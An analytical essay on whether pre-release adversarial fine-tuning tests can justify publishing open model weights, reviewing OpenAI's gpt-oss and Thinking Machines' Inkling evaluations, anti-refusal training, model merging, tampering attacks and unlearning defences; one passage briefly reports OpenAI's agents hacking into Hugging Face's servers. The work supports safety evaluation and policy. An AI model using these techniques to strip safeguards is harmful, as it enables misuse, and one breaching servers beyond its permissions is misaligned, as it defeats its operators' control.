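# Can adversarial fine-tuning tests before release justify publishing a model's weights?

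## The proposal and the argument for release

### Open weights and fine-tuning

A large language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through a website or a programming interface (API). Others publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download the model, run it and change it. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call such a model "open-weight" rather than "open source", because most developers who publish weights don't release the training data and pipeline.

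A model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, the stage in which it learns from trillions of words. The training run for gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025, took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller set of data. Chan, Bucknall and colleagues point out in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (2023) that it takes orders of magnitude less computing, data and expertise than pretraining. Developers use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can use it to teach the model to comply with them.

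In the OpenAI paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe two kinds of training that an attacker might attempt. Anti-refusal training makes a model comply with requests that its developer trained it to refuse, which exposes what the model already knows. Capability training is harder, because it tries to add skill in a dangerous domain such as biology or hacking. It can also happen by accident, because improving a model's general science or security skills may improve its dangerous ones too.

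In an adversarial fine-tuning assessment, a developer fine-tunes its own model in these ways before release and then measures the dangerous capabilities of the result. OpenAI calls this training "malicious fine-tuning". The assessment is a form of elicitation, which means trying to bring out the most that a model can do. The developer may also give the model tools such as a web browser, better prompts or many attempts at the same task.

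The tests come before release because nobody can take back published weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI has no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, observed that a hosting site can delete its copy of a model, but users who already have the weights can share them by other means. Mistral AI published one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls.

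A developer that publishes weights also can no longer see how people use the model. In a comment to the NTIA, OpenAI (2024) said that it and Microsoft had detected and disrupted state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and that it could not have done so if the hackers had been running their own copies. Later patches do little to help, because people who want to exploit a flaw have good reason not to install them.

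### Where the proposal comes from

The recommendation to test for fine-tuning before release appears in Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, which came out in September of that year with Chan and Bucknall among its authors. It is part of the second of their five recommendations, that rigorous risk assessments should inform any decision to publish a highly capable model. They ask for a more thorough assessment than a closed model would get, because the decision is irreversible. The assessors should consider how easily someone could strip out the safeguards and pass around an "uncensored" version, and how far malicious actors could worsen the risks by fine-tuning. Since it is hard to foresee how people will fine-tune a model, Seger and colleagues call it "crucial that red-teamers have fine-tuning access to the model ahead of release". (Red-teamers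 are testers who play the attacker.)

They also argue that when safeguards are easy to remove, it is often better for a model not to have the worrying capability at all. They cite the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.0. Users found it easy to switch off its safety filter, so for later versions the developer, Stability AI, removed inappropriate pictures from the training data instead.

In a paper published three months later, Chan and colleagues argue that cheaper fine-tuning of "downloadable models" may increase hazard, meaning the severity and prevalence of sources of harm. (They treat risk as the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, but consider only hazard.) They reason that as costs fall, an attack becomes worthwhile for more of the people who already want to carry one out, while states that want to deter attacks benefit less, because cheaper fine-tuning does little to help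 them identify attackers.

They discuss evaluation only briefly. They expect more people to build models capable enough to need testing, and they grant that this part of the hazard would not grow if someone could robustly evaluate those models before deployment. But robust methods "are still lacking", expert testing is expensive, and it would be hard to make scattered and perhaps anonymous developers pay for it. They mean evaluations of the models that other people make from the original, not fine-tuning tests that the original developer runs before release.

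Their mitigations do not include a release test either. They suggest research into models that resist fine-tuning for harmful tasks, ideally so well that training a model from scratch would be just as easy, and into unlearning, which removes hazardous information from a model. Neither line of research has made much progress. Casper and colleagues, reviewing the field in March 2026, found that the best defences withstood only several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning when outsiders attacked them. They add that even thousands of steps might take an attacker minutes and cost tens of dollars. This probably explains much of the interest in the release test, since a developer that cannot prevent harmful fine-tuning can at least try to measure what it would achieve.

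OpenAI committed to this principle in its comment to the NTIA of 27 March 2024. It wrote that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release should cover "a reasonable range" of the changes an attacker could feasibly make to the model, including fine-tuning. It wanted only developers whose models cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to assess catastrophic risk, because the expense would be a small fraction of their budgets but could be a substantial fraction for small training runs. When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it quoted this passage in the model card as the basis for its testing.

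By 2026 the principle was close to standard among researchers. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model requires analyzing the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues call such evaluations necessary, but in March 2026 they knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running one before release.

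Seger and colleagues and OpenAI hold that a rigorous risk assessment should take harmful fine-tuning into account. The claim that a developer may publish a model's weights once the test has gone well goes further. Wallace and colleagues write only that their results "contributed to" OpenAI's decision, and that their paper makes no final determination of the risk.

### Two standards for an acceptable result

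Somebody has to decide which assessment scores are good enough to justify release. One standard is absolute risk, the danger a model poses judged against a fixed level of capability. OpenAI uses the levels in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking severe risks. A model has High capability if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. In biology, that means giving novices meaningful help, beyond what they could otherwise get, towards creating known biological threats.

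The other standard is marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what is already available. Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, urged the NTIA to use this standard and defined it as the increase in risk relative to closed models or to older technologies such as search engines. OpenAI made a narrower comparison in the gpt-oss model card, asking whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. The choice of baseline can change the answer, because a capability that is new among open models may already exist in closed ones, where the provider can still monitor and block its use.

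A model can also meet one standard and fail the other. It could reach High capability but add almost nothing if people could already download an equally capable model, or it could fall well below High and still be far ahead of everything else available for download. Requiring a good result on both standards is therefore considerably stricter than accepting a good result on either. OpenAI applied both standards to gpt-oss and judged that both results favoured release.

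### The argument in five premises

None of the authors above lays out the whole path from test to release, but it needs something like the following:

1. What matters is what attackers can make the model do, not how the released version behaves.
2. The developer's fine-tunes represent those that attackers will make, now and later.
3. The developer's effort and skill at least match theirs.
4. The results stay below a danger level, or add little to what anyone can already download.
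5. A developer may irrevocably release a model that meets this standard.

The objection that nobody can test every fine-tune challenges premise 2. Seger and colleagues partly concede it in a footnote, where they warn that behaviour after release can shift in ways no one can test for beforehand. The objection that a laboratory gets less out of a model than determined actors would challenges premise 3. The two objections are separate, because a laboratory could be better at fine-tuning than any attacker and still overlook the one kind of training that matters, or choose the right kind and do it badly. In either case, much depends on the threat model, the developer's stated assumption about the attacker's money, skill, data and aims, because a test result is weak evidence about attackers who fall outside it.

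Premise 4 depends on scores that measure dangerous capabilities only indirectly. Developers cannot build a weapon to test whether a model helps, so they rely mostly on proxy evaluations. These are harmless tests of a skill that a harmful task would also need, such as spotting the mistake in a laboratory protocol. A low score on a good proxy suggests that the model lacks something an attacker would need, but a high score is harder to interpret.

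Premise 5 is a policy judgement that no experiment can supply. It also affects where the developer should draw the line in premise 4. Tse and colleagues argue that the threshold for concern should be lower for open-weight models, because safeguards and restricted access partly reduce the risk from a closed model. OpenAI's stated policy in 2024 was not to deploy a model at High risk unless mitigations brought the risk down to Medium. An attacker can often remove those mitigations once the weights are published, so a finding of High would leave the developer with little choice but to withhold the weights, at least until the outside world had better defences.

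### Evidence for the first premise

Premise 1 has the firmest support of the five. The best-known early evidence comes from Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, who summarised their experiments in Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024). They fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama-2-Chat and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both models then responded to most harmful prompts, including requests for tasks the training had not covered. The researchers inferred that fine-tuning had broadly removed the guardrails and exposed the models' underlying behaviour, rather than teaching them new bad behaviour. Fine-tuning on popular, entirely benign datasets also weakened refusals, but less.

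Undoing the safety training of larger models did not cost much more. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) briefly surveys such results, including one by Lermen and colleagues, who spent under $200 on computing to do this to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat.

These models are old, but newer safety training does not seem to hold up better against someone with the weights. Wallace and colleagues brought gpt-oss's refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to 0% while keeping its performance on general benchmarks. The released version had scored zero on one set of long biology questions only because it refused to answer them, so that score did not measure its knowledge of biology.

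People also do this outside laboratories. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models have been fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that many users will have neither the skill nor the incentive to do so. But Tse and colleagues note that once someone shares a single modified copy, many people who could not have made it themselves can have a model without working safeguards.

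*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) uses the same experiments to counter that restrictions on open weights are misdirected. It argues that because fine-tuning also broke the guardrails of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, the weakness affects every model that customers can fine-tune. This has some force as an argument about restrictions, but it does not weaken premise 1. If anything, it extends the premise to closed models with a fine-tuning service, whose developers should also want to know what customers can turn them into. However, the provider of such a service can screen the training data or withdraw the model, which a publisher of weights cannot do.

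This evidence is limited because nearly all of it concerns refusals. Chan and colleagues thought that removing safeguards would be extremely cheap and would not require hard-to-find data, but they were much less sure that attackers could add missing capabilities. Some of the relevant knowledge is tacit and does not appear on the internet. The low cost of anti-refusal training therefore shows that a developer must test what a model can do without its refusals, but leaves open how much capability an attacker could add. Even so, a model's lack of knowledge is not complete protection. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues in which a model ignorant of biological threats could still answer questions about them effectively when the researchers supplied a text containing the answer.

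## What two developers tested before release

### OpenAI's simulated attacker

OpenAI's test of gpt-oss-120b tried to add capability as well as remove refusals, so it bears on the question the cheaper experiments left open. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with strong machine learning knowledge, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect data on harmful skills, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could train the model much further but could not build one as good from scratch.

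The researchers simulated an attacker using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. They used OpenAI's in-house system for its own reasoning models, so they probably had better tools than most real attackers would. For the anti-refusal training, they rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to almost 0%. They then tried to raise the model's skill in biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, which the Preparedness Framework also tracks, because the model was not close to High capability there and they doubted that incremental fine-tuning would help much.

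### Biology

For biology, the researchers combined anti-refusal training with practice in using a web browser, because browsing had raised scores on biology tests in OpenAI's earlier work. They added specialist questions from public and in-house collections. They also added laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for the model to find, because the model had fallen furthest short of human experts on this task in early experiments. A novice probably couldn't have assembled some of this data, so the test gives a fairly generous estimate of what a novice could achieve.

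They compared the result with human experts and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that had been trained not to refuse. They also compared it with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The results on four internal evaluations were as follows.

| Evaluation | Skill tested | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against other open models |
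|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Knowledge and planning across the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | Below | Within noise of all three |
| Tacit knowledge | Know-how that people in the field rarely write down | 80% | Below | One point above | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published protocols | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
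| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below | Below | Significantly above |

The expert scores weren't all calculated the same way. On tacit knowledge, 80% is what the experts' most common answers would have scored together. An individual expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, which the model beat. The one-point lead over o3 also deserves little weight. Some of the evaluations have margins of error several points wide, and when OpenAI tested the release version of gpt-oss for its model card, instead of a near-final one, it reported that o3 scored highest on tacit knowledge too.

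SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. SecureBio also gave the model longer design tasks and had people probe it by hand. According to the model card, SecureBio found the model less reliable than o3 overall and its work shallower. Multiple-choice and short-answer tests may therefore have made the fine-tuned model and o3 look closer in ability than they were.

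Most of the improvement in biology came from the anti-refusal training and the browser. The researchers also checked whether OpenAI's precautions during pretraining, which were to filter out hazardous material and roughly halve several biology datasets, had made a difference. They gave the same anti-refusal training to o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without the halving, and found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology. This suggests that cutting a model's biology data may do little to make it safer. More reassuringly, Wallace and colleagues also infer that an attacker might not gain much quickly by putting such data back.

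### Cybersecurity

The cybersecurity training used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. The researchers kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. They also used five cyber ranges, emulated networks where the model must chain many steps into a complete attack.

Training barely helped. The model's score on professional challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and the model card puts it three percentage points below o3. On the cyber ranges every model scored 0% without hints, o3 included. (The paper reports some success with hints, but the model card reports none.)

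The two things that had helped most in biology helped little here. The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up something helpful in only 4%. Most failures were lapses in general competence, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early on a promising approach. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on such skills, so Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that specialised practice added little.

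Every model scored zero, which is reassuring, but the score doesn't measure how close any of them came to succeeding. A somewhat better model might have solved several ranges.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews such tests, concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either domain.

### Thinking Machines' narrower test

The AI company Thinking Machines fine-tuned two of its models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, before publishing their weights in 2026. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company's post from July of that year, says the aim was to elicit worst-case capabilities. But the only training the company describes is anti-refusal training. It then ran the resulting variants on its tests of weapons-related knowledge and hacking. It reports no attempt to make the models more skilled in those areas.

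The company found that the variants gave no new help with dangerous tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. It also gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling. One of them, FAR.AI, looked for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of the four found capabilities that would meaningfully add to the risk from existing open models.

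OpenAI's results suggest that Thinking Machines may not have missed much by leaving out capability training, because removing refusals accounted for a good part of the gain in biology and specialised training hardly improved hacking. But those results come from one model, which had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning before the test. They also give no reason to leave out the browser, which mattered a good deal in biology, and Thinking Machines doesn't mention training its variants to use one. Its post doesn't give scores, a training budget or the names of the comparison models, so outsiders can't judge how hard the company tried.

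Thinking Machines judged its models mainly by marginal risk, reasoning that they were not the most capable available, and reports no comparison with a fixed danger level. Beyond test scores, it considered whether the models' ability to handle images and audio, or the ease of customising them, could make harmful capabilities easier to use. This was sensible, because OpenAI had counted gpt-oss being text-only as a limit on its usefulness in a laboratory, and Inkling does not have that limit.

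### How far below High?

For premise 4, OpenAI offered both an absolute finding and a marginal one, and the two are not equally secure.

The evidence for the absolute finding is largely a comparison with o3. Fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally no better than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. The margin was wide in cybersecurity, where OpenAI considered even its best models at the time to be well below the threshold.

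The margin was much smaller in biology. METR (2025), an independent evaluation organisation that reviewed OpenAI's method, describes o3 as close to the High threshold and above the expert baseline on three of four biology evaluations. OpenAI had also started treating a newer system, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology less than three weeks before it released gpt-oss. A model that roughly matches o3 on outside tests is therefore close to the High threshold, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how close because the company hasn't published its thresholds.

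The main reason gpt-oss stayed below the threshold was its weakness at troubleshooting protocols. It already beat experts on long-form questions about biological threats. Giving troubleshooting a lot of weight is reasonable, since a novice with a failed experiment and no one to ask is unlikely to get much further. Still, the absolute finding in biology depended heavily on this one kind of skill, which other developers could expect to improve just by training better general models.

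### How little did the release add?

OpenAI's tests probably overstated the difference between gpt-oss and three rival open models. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss and gave it a browser, but didn't fine-tune the rivals because it lacked the capacity to train them all. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore underestimated the rivals' worst case. An attacker could fine-tune Kimi K2 as well, and would probably get more out of it than OpenAI's scores indicate. This bias supports the conclusion that the release added little risk, since the real difference was probably smaller than the measured one.

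But the omission also means nobody knew how dangerous the baseline was. If Kimi K2 could have reached High capability after fine-tuning, gpt-oss would have passed the marginal test even more easily.

The baseline also changed during testing. OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, which the fine-tuned model generally outscored. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through, and OpenAI cited their performance in the model card as confirmation that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. If OpenAI had finished testing a few weeks earlier, it might have had to report a larger marginal risk for the same model.

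On TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss beat the other open models, including the newer ones, by a statistically significant margin both before and after fine-tuning. This complicates the case for release, because weakness at troubleshooting was the main reason the model stayed below High. Wallace and colleagues concede that the release may add a small amount of new biological capability, and troubleshooting is probably where it adds most.

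A comparison of scores also leaves out how easily people can run each model. Wallace and colleagues mention ease of use as a factor they did not measure. A model that only matches its rivals on every test can still give more people access to the same capability if it is easier to run. This could matter for gpt-oss, since OpenAI designed the larger model to fit on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor and the smaller one to run with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory.

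The paper's stated conclusion changed slightly between versions. The abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, reports the same findings but no longer mentions OpenAI's decision. Wallace and colleagues instead conclude that the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss "is limited". This claim about marginal risk is plausible for August 2025, given the evidence above.

### The case for judging by marginal risk

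Withholding a model protects nobody if people can already download an equally dangerous one, and it deprives them of any good the model would have done. Thinking Machines makes a version of this argument, pointing out that defenders already have to deal with models at or above Inkling's level.

Open weights can benefit security. After OpenAI's agents hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, the company used open-weight models to help investigate because the guardrails on advanced closed models misclassified its work as an attack, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (October 2026). The article also reports on a letter in which more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The companies accepted that open models carry "real and distinct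 risks" but argued that defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use.

A marginal finding also has one advantage over an absolute one when a release can't be undone, as premise 5 assumes. Nobody can recall the rival models either, so the baseline never falls. An absolute finding can become outdated if people find better ways to train or equip the released model.

The argument works well for a single release by a developer whose rivals have already published something equivalent, but less well for a long series of releases.

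### A series of small steps

Wallace and colleagues themselves warn against judging open-weight releases by marginal risk alone. A series of releases could bring open models to High capability, or to Critical, the level above it, even if no single release is a large improvement.

Suppose each new open model scores three points higher than the previous best on a test of dangerous skills. Each developer can truthfully report that its release adds little, and three points may be within the margin of error. But after ten releases, the best open model scores thirty points higher than at the start. If the danger level is twenty points above the starting score, the seventh release crosses it, even though its developer had as good a case for publishing as the other nine.

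This happens because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. A fixed limit would prevent it, so OpenAI's use of both standards is better than Thinking Machines' reliance mainly on marginal risk. A developer could also measure marginal risk against what was available on a fixed date, but that is effectively an absolute standard.

A fixed limit restrains only the developers that follow it. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish weights, and note that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous. Once that model is out, every developer that judges by marginal risk may treat it as part of the baseline, so the least cautious of the capable developers can set the limit for the others.

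Even if a careless developer has already released a model above the danger level, a careful one has a reason to wait. Thinking Machines observes that a model held back today can become less risky later as defences improve. The developer can still publish next year if it waits, but it can't undo a release. Marginal reasoning alone ignores this value of waiting, and would probably favour release, at least if the careful developer's model is no easier to misuse.

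### Open models since August 2025

OpenAI's results are now dated. Its closed comparison model was o3, and a score below o3 no longer indicates that a model is well behind the frontier. The change is clearest in hacking. In 2025, no model in OpenAI's test could complete a simple cyber range unaided. According to Thinking Machines, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, and had written working exploits without human guidance.

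Open models trail closed ones by 6 to 12 months, according to earlier research cited by Casper and colleagues. Özcan and colleagues cite an older estimate by the research institute Epoch AI of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. According to CBS News, Moonshot AI says that Kimi K3, its most capable open-weight model, still trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI but beats Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. This is the developer's own claim, and a result in ordinary programming may not carry over to hacking or biology.

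If the 6-to-12-month delay applied to hacking, an open model would match Mythos Preview between October 2026 and April 2027. This extrapolation is crude, but it suggests how soon a developer might face a model that passes the marginal test and clearly fails an absolute one. Wallace and colleagues wrote that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High capability, and that safe releases would then need new methods. Thinking Machines likewise says that its approach will have to change as its models near the frontier.

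Casper and colleagues knew of no pre-release adversarial fine-tuning test besides OpenAI's. They examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of open-weight language models released in 2025, including Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3 and Microsoft's Phi-4. Six mentioned curating training data for safety, often in only a few sentences. They caution that a developer may have taken a precaution without documenting it.

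Inkling is the only clear addition since then. There is no known public report of a comparable test for the open-weight models that Meta, Mistral AI, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai released in 2026, such as Muse Glimmer, DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, or for any successor to gpt-oss. No developer is known to have withheld or delayed a model's weights because of such a test. These findings are weaker evidence than the survey by Casper and colleagues because they rest on general news coverage, not on a reading of each model's documentation.

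## The objection that no developer can test every fine-tune

Seger and colleagues conceded that people who fine-tune a model or build it into other systems can change its behaviour in ways that are "untestable at the pre-release stage". This counts against premise 2, that the developer's fine-tunes represent those that attackers will make, now and later.

The difficulty is partly logical, because one dangerous fine-tune is enough to show that attackers could make a model dangerous, but showing that they couldn't requires ruling out every fine-tune that anyone might try. No number of harmless results can do this, since the next attempt could turn out differently. Tests can therefore show that a model can be made at least as dangerous as the worst fine-tune found, but not that it can't be made more dangerous.

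Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that developers cannot test every prompt, because there are more possible prompts of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) than particles in the known universe. There are even more possible fine-tunes, since a dataset can contain thousands of longer texts and the attacker also decides how to train on them. Casper and colleagues call exhaustive testing "computationally prohibitive", because even a standard fine-tuning attack can vary in its algorithm, settings and length.

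### What a developer can't foresee

Attackers choose their own goals and data. A developer that tests fine-tunes for biology and hacking learns little about fine-tunes for other harmful purposes, and it can't train on data it doesn't have. Chan and colleagues observe that even the largest AI companies have small staffs compared with the open-source community, and may not have time for more than a handful of projects in parallel. They were explaining why cheaper fine-tuning would still help outsiders, but the same shortage limits how many kinds of misuse a company can test before release.

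Attackers can also combine the model with fine-tuned copies that the developer never had. Chan and colleagues describe methods for merging separately fine-tuned copies. In the research they cite, one copy learns a language and another learns a task, and the merged model can do the task in that language. Each contributor trains only one part and may have a legitimate reason for making it. Testing either part alone wouldn't reveal what the merged model can do. Chan and colleagues considered it "highly speculative" that people could merge expert-level models in this way, and there is still little evidence that they could. Casper and colleagues list merging among several changes known to weaken a model's safety, but say that researchers have not yet tested defences against these changes.

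A developer also can't test its model with methods that haven't been invented yet. In the s1 paper (Muennighoff et al., 2025), fine-tuning on about 1,000 examples made an already released model much better at reasoning, and letting it reason for longer helped further. Anyone who had tested that model without these techniques would have underestimated it. The paper dealt with general reasoning, not dangerous skills, and the same techniques would probably add less to gpt-oss, which OpenAI had already trained extensively to reason.

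### How falling costs change the answer

A fine-tune that only a rich attacker can afford today may be affordable to a much poorer one later. Chan and colleagues give several reasons to expect this. One technique, LoRA, trains a small set of added numbers instead of all the model's weights. When its inventors applied it to GPT-3, they had about 10,000 times fewer numbers to train, and it appeared to work as well as full fine-tuning. Combining LoRA with less precise storage of the weights reduced the memory needed for fine-tuning fifteenfold.

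People can also share the cost through decentralised training, which spreads the work over computers in different places, so they don't need a data centre. In one experiment, this took 1.7 to 3.5 times as long as training in a modern data centre, even though the network was 100 times slower. The total cost may go up, but each member of a large group pays less.

Suppose a dangerous fine-tune costs $3 million when the developer publishes the weights, and an attacker has $100,000. The attacker can afford it once the cost falls thirtyfold. Chan and colleagues borrow a rate from research on computer vision, where the computing needed for a given level of performance halved every nine months. At that rate, the attacker would have to wait 9 × log₂(30) months, or about 44. The wait would be 37 months if the cost fell threefold each year, and 23 months if it fell sixfold.

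Chan and colleagues' own estimate seems much more reassuring. They calculated that if GPT-4 cost $100 million to train, it would take about 12 years for the cost to fall to $1,000. They were answering people who say that dangerous capabilities will soon be widely available anyway, and they thought such a long delay would be extremely useful for building defences. But their figure is for training a model from scratch, and it requires costs to fall 100,000-fold. At the same rate, an attacker with $100,000 would have to wait about seven and a half years to train the $100 million model, but less than four years to do a $3 million fine-tune of published weights.

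These numbers are rough because the rates describe pretraining, and fine-tuning may not get cheaper as quickly. Its cost could fall more slowly if the main expense is expert data, because better algorithms don't lower what experts charge. It could fall faster if models learn to produce good training data themselves, which Chan and colleagues thought plausible but unproven in 2023.

### Limiting the claim to a stated attacker

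A developer can reply by claiming only that a particular kind of attacker, with a certain budget, can't make the model dangerous within a certain time. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, recommend claims of this kind for defences against fine-tuning and compare them to the ratings on safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover explosives or attacks lasting a whole weekend, but it is still useful to a buyer.

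This reply deals with the logical problem, because tests can support a limited claim and outsiders can check it. OpenAI took a step towards such a claim by assuming a seven-figure budget. Time is harder to limit, because someone with a copy of the weights can keep working on them for years, whereas a burglar who needs more than 15 minutes risks getting caught.

A large test budget helps with this problem. If the developer spends $3 million on fine-tuning and the result is acceptable, an attacker with $100,000 will have to wait roughly two to four years, at the rates above, for the cost to fall enough to repeat that work. The test therefore covers poorer attackers for some time after release, but it covers rich ones much less well. By the time the cost has fallen thirtyfold, $3 million will buy fine-tuning that would have cost $90 million at release. Some companies could spend that much immediately,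 including one that retrains and re-releases the model, a case METR raised when it reviewed OpenAI's method.

A limited claim can be true when the developer makes it and become false later, while the weights remain available. A developer that relies on such a claim should say how long it expects the claim to hold.

### Looking for the maximum

Most fine-tunes have nothing to do with danger. People train models to write in a house style or answer questions about their products, and safety testers can ignore nearly all of this. Testers need to find the highest dangerous capability that anyone can reach through fine-tuning. They can look for it directly by training the model to score as high as possible on tests of dangerous capability. If several different training methods level off at about the same score, testers have some reason to think they are near a limit.

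Some evidence suggests that such limits exist. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research by Jain and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning "rarely alters the underlying model capabilities" and typically adds only a thin "wrapper" on top of them. If this is generally true, pretraining largely determines what attackers can get out of a model, and the variety of possible fine-tunes matters less than it seems to. OpenAI's cybersecurity result is consistent with this, since specialised training hardly improved the model.

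I would be too quick, however, to treat a levelling-off as the model's limit.

The highest capability that testers reach through fine-tuning may only be the limit of their methods. In the s1 result, for example, the model may well have had most of the necessary ability all along, and a tester without the right method would still have missed it.

### Whether some attacks predict others

Testers could cover more attacks if they could use a model's response to one attack to predict its response to others. Che and colleagues looked for such patterns in versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. They applied eight unlearning methods to suppress its knowledge of dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful applications. They saved eight versions from each method and added one that another group had published, for a total of 65 models.

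They then attacked every model in 11 ways. In five of the attacks, they searched for prompts that would bring the knowledge back. In the other six, they changed the model itself by fine-tuning it, removing some of its weights or disturbing its internal calculations. After each attack, they measured how much the model's score rose on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice proxy test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

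Three underlying factors accounted for 89% of the variation across the 11 sets of results, which would be unlikely if each attack had exploited a different weakness. The stronger of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. When the UK AI Security Institute supplied prompt attacks that most of the team had not seen, fine-tuning matched or beat them on 60 of the 65.

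This is good evidence that fine-tuning can help testers anticipate the effects of prompts they haven't thought of. But premise 2 requires the developer's fine-tunes to predict other people's fine-tunes, and the results on that question are less encouraging. Che and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning attacks differed significantly even from one another, and the most important of the three factors seemed to separate these attacks from all the others.

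The experiment was also narrow. All 65 models came from the same original, and many were successive versions from a single training run, so their weaknesses were probably more alike than those of unrelated models would be. The attacks recovered knowledge that the model had before unlearning, so the experiment didn't test whether success in adding one new skill predicts success in adding another.

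Che and colleagues predicted the worst prompt attack more accurately when they included tampering results, and the best predictions usually drew on attacks of different types. So a developer with a limited budget should learn more from a few very different attacks than from many similar ones. But Casper and colleagues report that there is no general understanding of which attacks are necessary and which are redundant, so the developer still has to guess which ones to choose.

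### Measuring resistance by the amount of training

Developers can also avoid listing every fine-tune by stating how much harmful training a model can withstand. O'Brien and colleagues tried to raise that amount by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model. They filtered documents on topics related to biological threats out of the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. These models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the comparison defences withstood.

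O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their attack used "not a very large amount" of training. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 at a rental price of $3 per chip per hour. An attacker who can do that can easily train for longer. The researchers think good data may be a greater obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make and truly hazardous data could be harder to obtain. But they don't know how the effort put into a dataset relates to the harm it can do.

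None of their defences held when they combined fine-tuning with a text that contained the answer. They note that this may matter less if a search tool can find the answer, because a person could then use the tool without the model, and the model may add little.

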